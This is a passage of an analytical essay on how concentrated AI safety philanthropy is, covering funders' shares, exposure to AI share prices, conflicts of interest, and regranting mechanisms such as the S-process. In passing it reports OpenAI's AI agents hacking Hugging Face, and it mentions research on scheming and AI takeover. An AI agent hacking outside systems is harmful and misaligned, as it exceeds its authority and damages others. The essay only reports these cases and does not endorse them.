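The other funders are much smaller. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance, made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025 and may give about $20 million in 2026. Lightcone Commons planned to give around $20 million in its first round in 2026, but part of that money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives roughly $10 million a year, and Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund give a few million each.

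### How concentrated the funding is

The table uses Coefficient Giving's own totals and rough public estimates for the others. The 2026 figures are plans and projections.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 74.7% | 1,000 | 57.8% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 12.8% | 350 | 20.2% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14.5% |
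| Macroscopic | 30 | 6.4% | 100 | 5.8% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 6.2% | 30 | 1.7% |
| Total | 470 | | 1,730 | |

For 2025, the Herfindahl index is 0.747² + 0.128² + 0.064² + 0.062² = 0.58, so the effective number of funders is 1/0.58, or 1.7. For 2026, the index is 0.578² + 0.202² + 0.145² + 0.058² + 0.017² = 0.40, which gives 2.5 effective funders.

The 2026 figure depends on several doubtful choices:

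| Assumption for 2026 | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Five funders, as above | 2.5 |
| Add the six smaller funders | 2.7 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | 1.9 |
| Longview directs nothing after June | 2.2 |
| Coefficient Giving commits $1.3 billion | 2.2 |
| Count Coefficient Giving and Longview as one funder | 1.6 |
| A fifth of Coefficient Giving's money comes from many small donors | 3.6 |

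Adding the small funders makes little difference, and even that overstates their contribution because some money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Most of the increase since 2025 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose figure is among the least certain.

The last two rows show that funder diversity depends heavily on whether we count sources of wealth or sources of judgement. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If a similar fraction of its AI money comes from other donors, the field has more sources of wealth than the table suggests. But those donors rely on Coefficient Giving's advice, so they add little independent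 judgement.

The list may also miss a lot of money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2024, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security. That implies an AI safety and security total of $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The two figures may use different definitions, since the $168 million seems to leave out some policy work. Still, the gap is large enough that an effective number of 1.7 could be too low.

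### Companies and governments

AI companies employ many alignment researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (how a model works internally) in-house because it has commercial value as well as a public benefit. Companies rarely publish what they spend on this work. If three of them each spent $300 million a year, which is only a guess, counting them would raise the effective number of funders for 2026 from 2.5 to 4.7.

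That would help idea diversity if the companies pursued different approaches. It would do much less for resilience, because a nonprofit that lost its main grant could not apply for most of this money. Companies fund some outside research, but the sums can be small. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for the company's model-training service.

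Government programmes are also fairly small. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe machine learning. These launch budgets add up to about $115 million over several years, little more than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, though later budgets may be larger.

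Public programmes in this field also rely partly on private funders. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the National Science Foundation's programme, and the Alignment Project's partners at launch included Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. But governments get their money from taxes, so a fall in one company's share price would hardly affect them.

Government AI safety institutes have trouble competing for researchers. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger says they have struggled to keep staff. Berger also says that Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

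### Wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth another $75 billion at that valuation. The board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by a further 50% above a set baseline.

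Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give. Olson reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, and that the company matched some early employees' donations three to one. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has arrived yet.

Not all of this money will go to AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that they gave the money to improve the lives of farm animals after a popular podcast discussed the subject. Anthropic suggests using the Public Benefit Fund for large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It does not propose moving its safety research into the fund.

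Anthropic shares already matter to the field's largest funder. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in the company early, and a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about sixteen months earlier, and says it makes up most of the Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. If his figure is right, the stake could cover nearly four years of Coefficient Giving's total spending on grants at the 2026 level, which Smith reports will be about $2 billion.

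### A fall in AI share prices

The funding-risk formula shows how much this shared source of wealth matters. Suppose AI share prices affect every funder's budget equally, and each budget also varies for reasons unrelated to the other funders. The correlation between any two budgets, ρ, is then the fraction of each budget's variance that comes from AI share prices. The effective number of independent funders is 1/[H + ρ(1 − H)].

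| Fraction of variance from AI shares (ρ) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation ρ was 0 in 2025 and is 0.3 in 2026, its rise has cancelled the whole benefit of the new funding. Nobody has measured ρ, but it has probably risen. The OpenAI Foundation has become a funder, and its endowment is largely OpenAI shares. The Moskovitz–Tuna stake in Anthropic has also grown a lot. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. Chen founded Manifund, so he knows the field's funders well, but he has not published figures.

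Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. To illustrate, if all of the OpenAI Foundation's giving and half of everyone else's depended on AI shares, and that part fell by 80%, the field would lose about $790 million of its $1.73 billion, or 46%. Donors who don't depend on AI shares would have to more than double their giving to replace it.

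Giving would probably fall more slowly than share prices. After an 80% fall, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would still be worth $26 billion, or 26 times what it plans to give away in 2026, so it could keep its grants going for years. The Moskovitz–Tuna stake would fall to about $1.5 billion, less than Coefficient Giving gives away in a year, though the couple have other wealth.

The larger danger may be that organisations expand expecting money that never arrives. Coefficient Giving is building up the field so that organisations can use a possible wave of new donations. If share prices fall before most of the new donors have given, the field could be left with more staff than its remaining funders want to support, much as if it had lost a large funder.

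A crash might also make the research less urgent, and one of Chen's commenters suggests that safety funding would then be worth much less. This is plausible if share prices fell because AI had stopped improving. But they could also fall because competitors had driven down the prices of AI services or, as Chen suggests, because a government had shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival. In either case, AI would keep advancing while safety funding shrank.

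### Conflicts of interest

A funder that owns shares in an AI company can have a financial interest in the research it pays for. This matters most for organisations that evaluate AI models, because their findings can affect a company's reputation and the rules it faces.

Bass makes this charge against METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. He argues that METR depends on funders whose wealth depends on Anthropic, so it cannot risk harming the company. He also thinks that the same money supports journalism that exaggerates the dangers of AI, and that this helps Anthropic win favourable regulation.

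Bass's two claims predict opposite biases. If METR wanted to protect Anthropic's share price, it would normally play down the risks of Anthropic's models, but if alarm is good for Anthropic, METR would exaggerate them. A theory that fits both reassuring and alarming results is hard to test. Bass also overstates the connection when he writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", since the link he describes is through a donor's investments.

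The worry about bias is stronger if it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. In Holman and Bruner's model, a drug company biased a whole field simply by funding researchers whose methods already suited it. A funder with Anthropic shares could have a similar effect if it tended to prefer evaluators who thought Anthropic was unusually careful, even if those evaluators were sincere and every grant looked reasonable on its own.

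The interest could also affect how evaluators treat a competitor. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood Research was one of the two main outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the incident. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A group whose main backers had a stake in Anthropic was therefore investigating Anthropic's largest rival. There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's work, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood. But in Oostrom's drug trials, sponsorship made the most difference when rival companies funded the studies.

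Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on how highly investors value AI companies. An evaluator whose budget grows with the whole industry might find it awkward to conclude that the industry should stop, even if it had no reason to favour one company.

#### Replies to the worry

One reply is that the donors do not stand to profit personally, because Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. However, their future grants may still depend on the share price. Moskovitz has also publicly worried that AI, and Anthropic in particular, is advancing too quickly for society to control. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on these worries, which also notes that he had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

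Another reply is that the donors do not choose the grants. Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate the grants, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. However, the separation is incomplete, because Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund opportunities that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. An evaluator that wanted to keep its funding could therefore have some reason to consider the donors' views.

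Coefficient Giving has gone further with its own investments. It will normally give any shares it receives from new investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The purpose is to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. This is a much cleaner solution than separating donors from decisions, because Coefficient Giving would gain nothing if the companies succeeded. But it does not cover the couple's existing stake in Anthropic.

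Selling that stake and buying a broad mix of investments would reduce the conflict of interest and the risk from a crash. But it would give up any further gains on Anthropic's shares, which could pay for a lot of research.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has the power to appoint the company's board, and has put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of its AI resilience grants. An evaluator of OpenAI's models that took the foundation's money would depend on the company's largest nonprofit shareholder. It would help if the foundation adopted a public rule that it will not fund evaluations of OpenAI, or will fund them only through an outside panel.

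Grantees can protect themselves by having several funders. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. It is then easier to publish something one funder dislikes, provided the others do not own shares in the same companies.

### The largest funder's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving itself argued for more funders in October 2025. One reason was that Good Ventures does not want to fund everything that looks promising, and some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, may be a poor fit for it. Another was that a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. A European group benefits from recognisably European donors, and a conservative group from conservative ones. This second reason applies less to technical alignment research, where readers can check a proof or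 an experiment without caring much who paid for it.

Coefficient Giving also argued that other funders could correct its mistakes. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. The Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in that area, and Coefficient Giving later had to catch up. This is some of the best direct evidence that a second funder has helped the field, because the dominant funder is admitting an error. But it is only one example, and Coefficient Giving did not estimate how much the smaller fund's grants achieved.

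Coefficient Giving adds that it can usually point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was trying to attract donors at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic. The gap comes partly from limits on what Good Ventures will fund, so it would shrink if Good Ventures relaxed them.

Coefficient Giving also offers to advise the new donors, and has already advised more than 20. Donors who follow its recommendations make the field's funding more secure but do little to correct the field's blind spots. Coefficient Giving seems aware of this, since it welcomed the independent advice that Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund provide.

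In a public discussion in July 2026, Berger said that his organisation, Coefficient Giving, might grow a lot in the coming wave of AI philanthropy but that there was plenty of room for others: "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." He was talking about philanthropy across many causes, but in AI safety Coefficient Giving already supplies most of the known philanthropic money. He also told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

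Whether he is right about AI safety will depend on whose advice the new donors take. He told Smith that new AI wealth could produce around $40 billion of giving a year if donors spent 10% of it annually. Suppose 5% of that, or $2 billion, goes to AI safety, and existing funders keep giving at their 2026 levels. If thousands of donors each choose their own grants, the effective number of funders rises from 2.5 to nearly 12. If they all follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, it falls to 1.5. Even if the donors choose their own grants, most of them would own shares in the same few companies, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their budgets, the field's funding would be no more secure than with 1.8 independent funders.

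## Evidence on whether alignment's funders have narrowed its ideas

A funder that supplies most of a field's money could narrow the field's ideas without meaning to, simply by turning down whatever its staff find unconvincing. It could also widen them by paying for work that nobody else wants. To tell which has happened in alignment research, we would need to know what the field would have studied if several independent funders had given the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but some kinds of evidence would help:

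- Topics that only one funder supports. They are at risk if it loses interest, but they may also exist only because of it.
- Topics that shrink after a funder leaves and do not recover.
- Researchers who change their plans to suit a funder. They have little reason to admit this publicly while they still need its money.
- Good proposals that every funder refuses. Funders have to refuse most proposals, so someone independent would need to judge which ones were good.

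Most of the available evidence comes from one episode and from what the people involved wrote about it online. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several areas.

Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations. Researchers could sort both lists by topic and correlate the two funders' topic rankings, as Madsen did for Danish funders, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would be harder than in Denmark because some of the largest alignment grants support whole organisations rather than projects.

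The funders' stated priorities differ. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and in cooperation between them, and Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research. But Danish funders' money converged even though their missions also differed.

### A shared culture

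The main academic study of alignment's intellectual culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024). It examines online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. The introduction imagines a computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career based on its discussions, and ends up at a technology company, still reading papers posted on the community's forums.

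Ahmed and colleagues write that many of the FTX Future Fund's grants strengthened this community and spread its influence, but a field can grow without narrowing. They also chose not to examine in depth parallel communities such as AI ethics, which concentrates on present-day harms. Without that comparison, the study can't show that alignment research is narrower than other fields or that its funders made it so. Funders and researchers may think alike because they came from the same movement. If so, replacing one large funder with five from that movement would do little to broaden the field's ideas.

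Mainstream computer science may not be much freer. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from the same special issue arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

Interviews suggest that alignment researchers disagree quite a lot, and more than an outsider might infer. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how advanced AI might turn out and which research would reduce existential risk the most. The interviewer told them to give their own views without deferring to others and did not ask about funders, so the answers show what the experts believed but not what they could get funding to study.

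The field's distance from universities may make its funders more influential. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is a salary that doesn't depend on grants, which let neural network researchers at universities keep working when ARPA had no interest in them. Researchers at alignment nonprofits usually have nothing similar.

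### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new ones. The sub-causes it was leaving received less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of the funding in any one focus area. If it was giving about $600 million a year, as one critic estimated, the cut was less than $30 million a year.

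Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving published a list of the areas. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving announced the change in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters compiled a partial list. It included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", meaning research on whether AI systems could matter morally. Oliver Habryka said that Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs, could no longer get grants either. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning. Much early alignment research came from this community.

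The AI topics on this list are at the edge of alignment research, and Good Ventures kept funding the technical core. The boundary between the two is unclear, though. One commenter argued that we might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by making deals with AI systems, such as paying them to reveal that they are misaligned. To do that, we would need to know what AI systems want, if anything, which is also a question about digital minds.

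#### The reasons

Good Ventures explained that new causes took up too much of its leaders' time and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more strongly. This is plausible for a foundation with no staff of its own. Moskovitz added in the comments that grants also took his attention, caused him stress and used up his political influence, and that he had cut areas where he had little conviction and saw a lot of potential for trouble. For instance, he was not convinced that insects should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He also disliked finding out that his money had given a platform to people he loathed.

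Habryka thought the main reason was reputation. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argued that Coefficient Giving could now support only projects whose reputational risk was *obviously* low, because its staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" because Coefficient Giving had sent only a written reply. A listener commented that Moskovitz's objections to the rationality community were probably moral.

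A funder's reason for avoiding a topic affects how much additional funders would help. Other prominent donors may also fear bad publicity and so avoid the same topics. They are less likely to share a personal disagreement, so another donor might fund the work.

Berger apologised to the affected grantees and called the reliance on one funder "a structural risk". Moskovitz also wanted more funders, partly so that they would share the criticism.

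#### Who replaced the money

A few months later, grantees described what had happened to them in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024).

| Work that lost funding | Replacement by late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund, another foundation, filled the gap through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project, which had got 80–90% of its money through Coefficient Giving | The Navigation Fund planned to fill the gap through 2026 |
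| Rethink Priorities' work on insects | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities' work on digital minds | Some money, but no long-term commitments |
| Scientists studying insect sentience | Only part of the money |
| Leaf, which works with high-school students | None found |

Leaf lost its funding through a separate Coefficient Giving policy against community-building grants aimed at minors.

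One foundation replaced much of the money, as expected from the earlier arithmetic for such a small loss. But these accounts come from the few organisations that chose to reply, and most concern animals. They provide little evidence about whether anyone would replace Coefficient Giving's much larger support for technical alignment research.

Digital minds research recovered partly because Good Ventures reversed its position. In October 2025 Berger reported that it was again open to funding the topic, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and some work on macrostrategy (broad questions about humanity's long-term future) case by case. Longview and Macroscopic also support digital minds research. Good Ventures' support lapsed for about fifteen months. Shorter funding delays, of a few months, drove some people out of American biomedical labs, but nobody seems to have counted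 how many left digital minds research.

### Did applicants change their plans?

Habryka told Moskovitz that the 2024 decision would discourage people from thinking freely, even in areas that Good Ventures still supported. Moskovitz trusted his account of how people felt and accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This concession carries some weight, since a donor has an obvious reason to deny such an effect. But it relies on Habryka's impressions, and neither man named an abandoned project. The claim that alignment researchers tailor their work to Coefficient Giving still rests on anecdote. An anonymous survey of grantees and rejected applicants, run by someone who gives no grants, would be much better evidence.

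There is a more detailed dispute about right-of-centre AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, confirmed in *lukeprog's Quick takes* around the end of 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this work. But he thought this should not affect people's plans much, because good proposals were scarcer than money. Millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available from the donors his team advised, and in years of searching the team had found only a few projects it considered good enough.

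Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. He also thought the main donor's reluctance discouraged people from starting. Both men could be right. Suppose twenty people would each start a conservative AI policy group if they expected an even chance of funding, but only four would if they expected a one-in-ten chance. If they expect the lower odds, the funder sees four proposals and honestly reports a shortage.

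Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much other donors mattered. Habryka's best guess was that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Coefficient Giving influenced in 2024. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Coefficient Giving's later figures imply that Good Ventures' share was roughly 80% in 2025 across all causes.

In the discussion of lost funding, a commenter gave an AI model the list of Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants, asked it to look for right-leaning American organisations, and concluded that the public records contained none. Others pointed to older grants to the Niskanen Center, which has libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. The commenter admitted that some of the model's classifications were poor, and a list of one year's grants doesn't include what Coefficient Giving refused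 to fund. The dispute also concerns policy advocacy, where a donor's politics matter more than in technical research.

### Topics that a large funder created

The opposing case is that a large funder with expert staff can start lines of research that nobody else would support. Smith credits Coefficient Giving's ties to effective altruism with putting it "years ahead of the curve" on AI safety. Effective altruism, which critics blame for narrowing the field, also brought in money before most other donors were interested.

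*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a research team inside Coefficient Giving that Carlsmith joined in 2019 and later led. The team studied how soon advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, how much it might change the economy, and how it might cause a catastrophe. Team members wrote reports on scheming (an AI system pretending to be aligned so it can gain power later) and on how small groups could use AI to stage coups. They also studied making deals with misaligned AI systems, a topic close to the digital minds research that Good Ventures stopped funding. Carlsmith says he was less constrained there than he would have been in academic philosophy.

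Few other funders would have paid for this in 2019, when the field had little money. Still, Carlsmith is describing his own team with evident gratitude, and we do not know what independent researchers would have done with the same money.

A funder that produces influential research can also narrow a field, because applicants learn what its staff believe. Carlsmith writes that the team wanted sceptical outsiders to be able to follow its reasoning and point out mistakes, though it expected that most readers wouldn't engage that closely. One commenter on Berger's post had met people who treated how Coefficient Giving divides its budget as a guide to their own priorities. We can't tell from one comment how common such deference is.

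In 2025 Coefficient Giving invited technical proposals in 21 research areas. Inviting proposals in many areas is a simple way for a dominant funder to support variety, similar to Wu and O'Connor's suggestion of setting money aside for less promising theories. How much variety it adds depends on how the money is divided. If all 21 areas get equal amounts, the effective number of areas is 21. If two areas get a quarter of the money each and the other 19 split the rest equally, the effective number is about 7. Coefficient Giving also judged the proposals in every area, so an approach that its staff underrated could be rejected whichever area it was submitted under.

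### The S-process

A field can add independent judgement without finding new donors if its existing donors let other people choose grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with a procedure called the S-process. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describe how it works:

1. Organisations apply, and several evaluators read the applications.
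2. Each evaluator acts as if nobody else were giving money. For each project, they draw a curve showing how valuable each additional dollar would be. The curve usually falls as the project gets more money.
3. Evaluators read and criticise one another's assessments, and can revise their own.
4. Each donor ranks the evaluators in a similar way. A donor might trust Alice most until she has recommended her best projects, then divide further money between Alice and Bob.
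5. Software lets the evaluators take turns, each giving to the project that they value most at that point. If two of them want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.
6. Donors see where their money would go, adjust their choices, and commit.

Suppose Alice has $3 million to allocate and Bob has $1 million. Alice thinks a project should get $100,000, and Bob thinks $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so Alice pays $75,000 and Bob pays $25,000. Bob then pays the other $50,000 alone.

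Under the S-process, a project gets as much as its keenest supporter wants, provided that supporter has enough money. A panel that averaged its members' scores would probably reject an idea that one member loved and nine thought worthless, but the S-process can fund it. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the S-process is a polyarchy within a single fund. The drawback is the unilateralist's curse, since a harmful project also needs only one enthusiastic evaluator and a donor willing to follow their recommendation.

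#### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka opened the process to more donors through a platform called Lightcone Commons. According to Lightcone Commons, earlier versions of the software had already distributed over $100 million. Rounds are planned every three months, and evaluators can specialise instead of looking at every application. Some people also get budgets to make grants immediately. If evaluators support the same project in the next round, the grantor gets the money back to grant again.

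The announcement listed about $24 million in tentative commitments for the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. By my calculation, the effective number of funders was about four, which is higher than in the field as a whole, though those two donors accounted for over 60% of the commitments.

Moskovitz's contribution is the clearest example of a donor paying for judgement that differs from his usual advisers'. In 2024 Habryka told him that the combined portfolio of Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving was "quite bad for the world", and two years later Moskovitz put money into a platform that Habryka had built. The sum is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's planned spending on AI safety, but it could keep several small projects going.

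Lightcone Commons also makes it easier to apply to several funders. It has imported applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so applicants rejected by one of them can get another assessment without writing a new proposal. Specialised funders can use it too. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the organisation Ought, and those applications also enter the main round.

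#### Regranting on Manifund

Manifund's regranters can sometimes fund a project within days. Manifund also publishes its proposals, so researchers could follow those that failed to raise money and check whether any later succeeded elsewhere. The results would be some of the best available evidence on good ideas that funders missed.

Regranting lets someone other than the donor choose grants, but the donor may still be criticised for them. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent regranter to support unusual work, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. People in the city blamed Moskovitz, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. Donors who care about their reputations may therefore be unwilling to give regranters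 full freedom.

### Do the judges come from one community?

The evaluators for the first round of Lightcone Commons came largely from people already involved in alignment research or its funding. Habryka named seven, including himself. Two of the others were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. He also chose Caleb Parikh, who runs two of the funds that contributed money, Mowshowitz, who had taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who co-hosted the podcast in which Habryka criticised Coefficient Giving. Donors can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka selects the rest himself.

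People from one community can still disagree. Tallinn's evaluators have recommended grants for AI safety, longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. Muehlhauser, who is close to the same community, thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

Some features of Lightcone Commons could make evaluators' opinions more alike. Its staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and the evaluators can see one another's rankings by default. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, which gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. On the other hand, evaluators who debate in public may catch mistakes that each would have missed alone.

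The platform also collects the data needed to measure how independent its evaluators are. Several evaluators rank many of the same projects, so Lightcone Commons could calculate how strongly their rankings correlate before they see anyone else's. By the formula used earlier for funders' budgets, ten evaluators would count as 3.6 independent ones if their rankings had an average correlation of 0.2, and as only 1.6 if it were 0.6. Some correlation is desirable, because good evaluators should agree about projects that are clearly good or bad. To find shared blind spots, Lightcone Commons could ask a few competent outsiders, such as academics with no ties to effective altruism or LessWrong, to rank the same applications, and fund some of the projects that only the outsiders liked.

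## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund as a test

In 2022 AI safety gained a second very large funder, the FTX Future Fund. It opened in late February with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and closed in November when FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy was unrelated to the quality of the research the fund supported, so the closure is a useful test of the predictions from the natural experiments.

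### What the fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, 2022). AI received about $20 million, less than biosecurity ($30 million) or building up the effective altruism community ($34 million). The table shows how the fund chose its grants. The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

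| Method | All grants | $ million | AI grants | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |

Regrantors, people outside the FTX Future Fund with budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars, made most of the AI grants. The fund explained in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. The program started with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100. Fund staff checked regrantors' recommendations for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

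Many of these grants went to individuals. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. A regrant recipient recalls in Aceso Under Glass' blog post *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that the programme also funded many independent AI safety researchers. But one $5 million grant, to Ought for an AI research assistant called Elicit, equalled nearly half of what regrantors gave to AI.

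Beckstead and colleagues thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found. They also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make on their own judgement. If so, regranting mainly helped the fund find projects, and only about $6 million of the $31 million depended on trusting the regrantors' judgement. The share could be higher by number of grants, because eleven large grants made up $23 million of the total. These are also early estimates by the fund's own staff, who liked the programme.

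The open call brought in fewer outsiders than the staff had hoped. They received over 1,700 applications and funded 4%. Most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in their areas or in the effective altruism community. A commenter pointed out that the call was open for only three weeks, which may have been too short for people not already planning a project.

The fund gave the field a source of money separate from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but its judgement was less independent. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, had made similar grants at Open Philanthropy, and the team wrote that it relied extensively on outside advisers, including people who still worked there. The fund's regrantors added some variety of judgement.

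#### The Anthropic investment

FTX also put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic in 2021, before the Future Fund existed. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a *New York Times* count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. The Anthropic investment made up all but about $30 million of this, so the total is a very misleading measure of FTX's support for AI safety research.

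The difference mattered even more after the bankruptcy. FTX had received Anthropic shares for its investment, and in 2024 the people managing its bankruptcy sold about two thirds of them for $884 million, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). Anthropic did not have to return the money. FTX's grants had left it with nothing to sell, so its creditors could recover that money only from the recipients.

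### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

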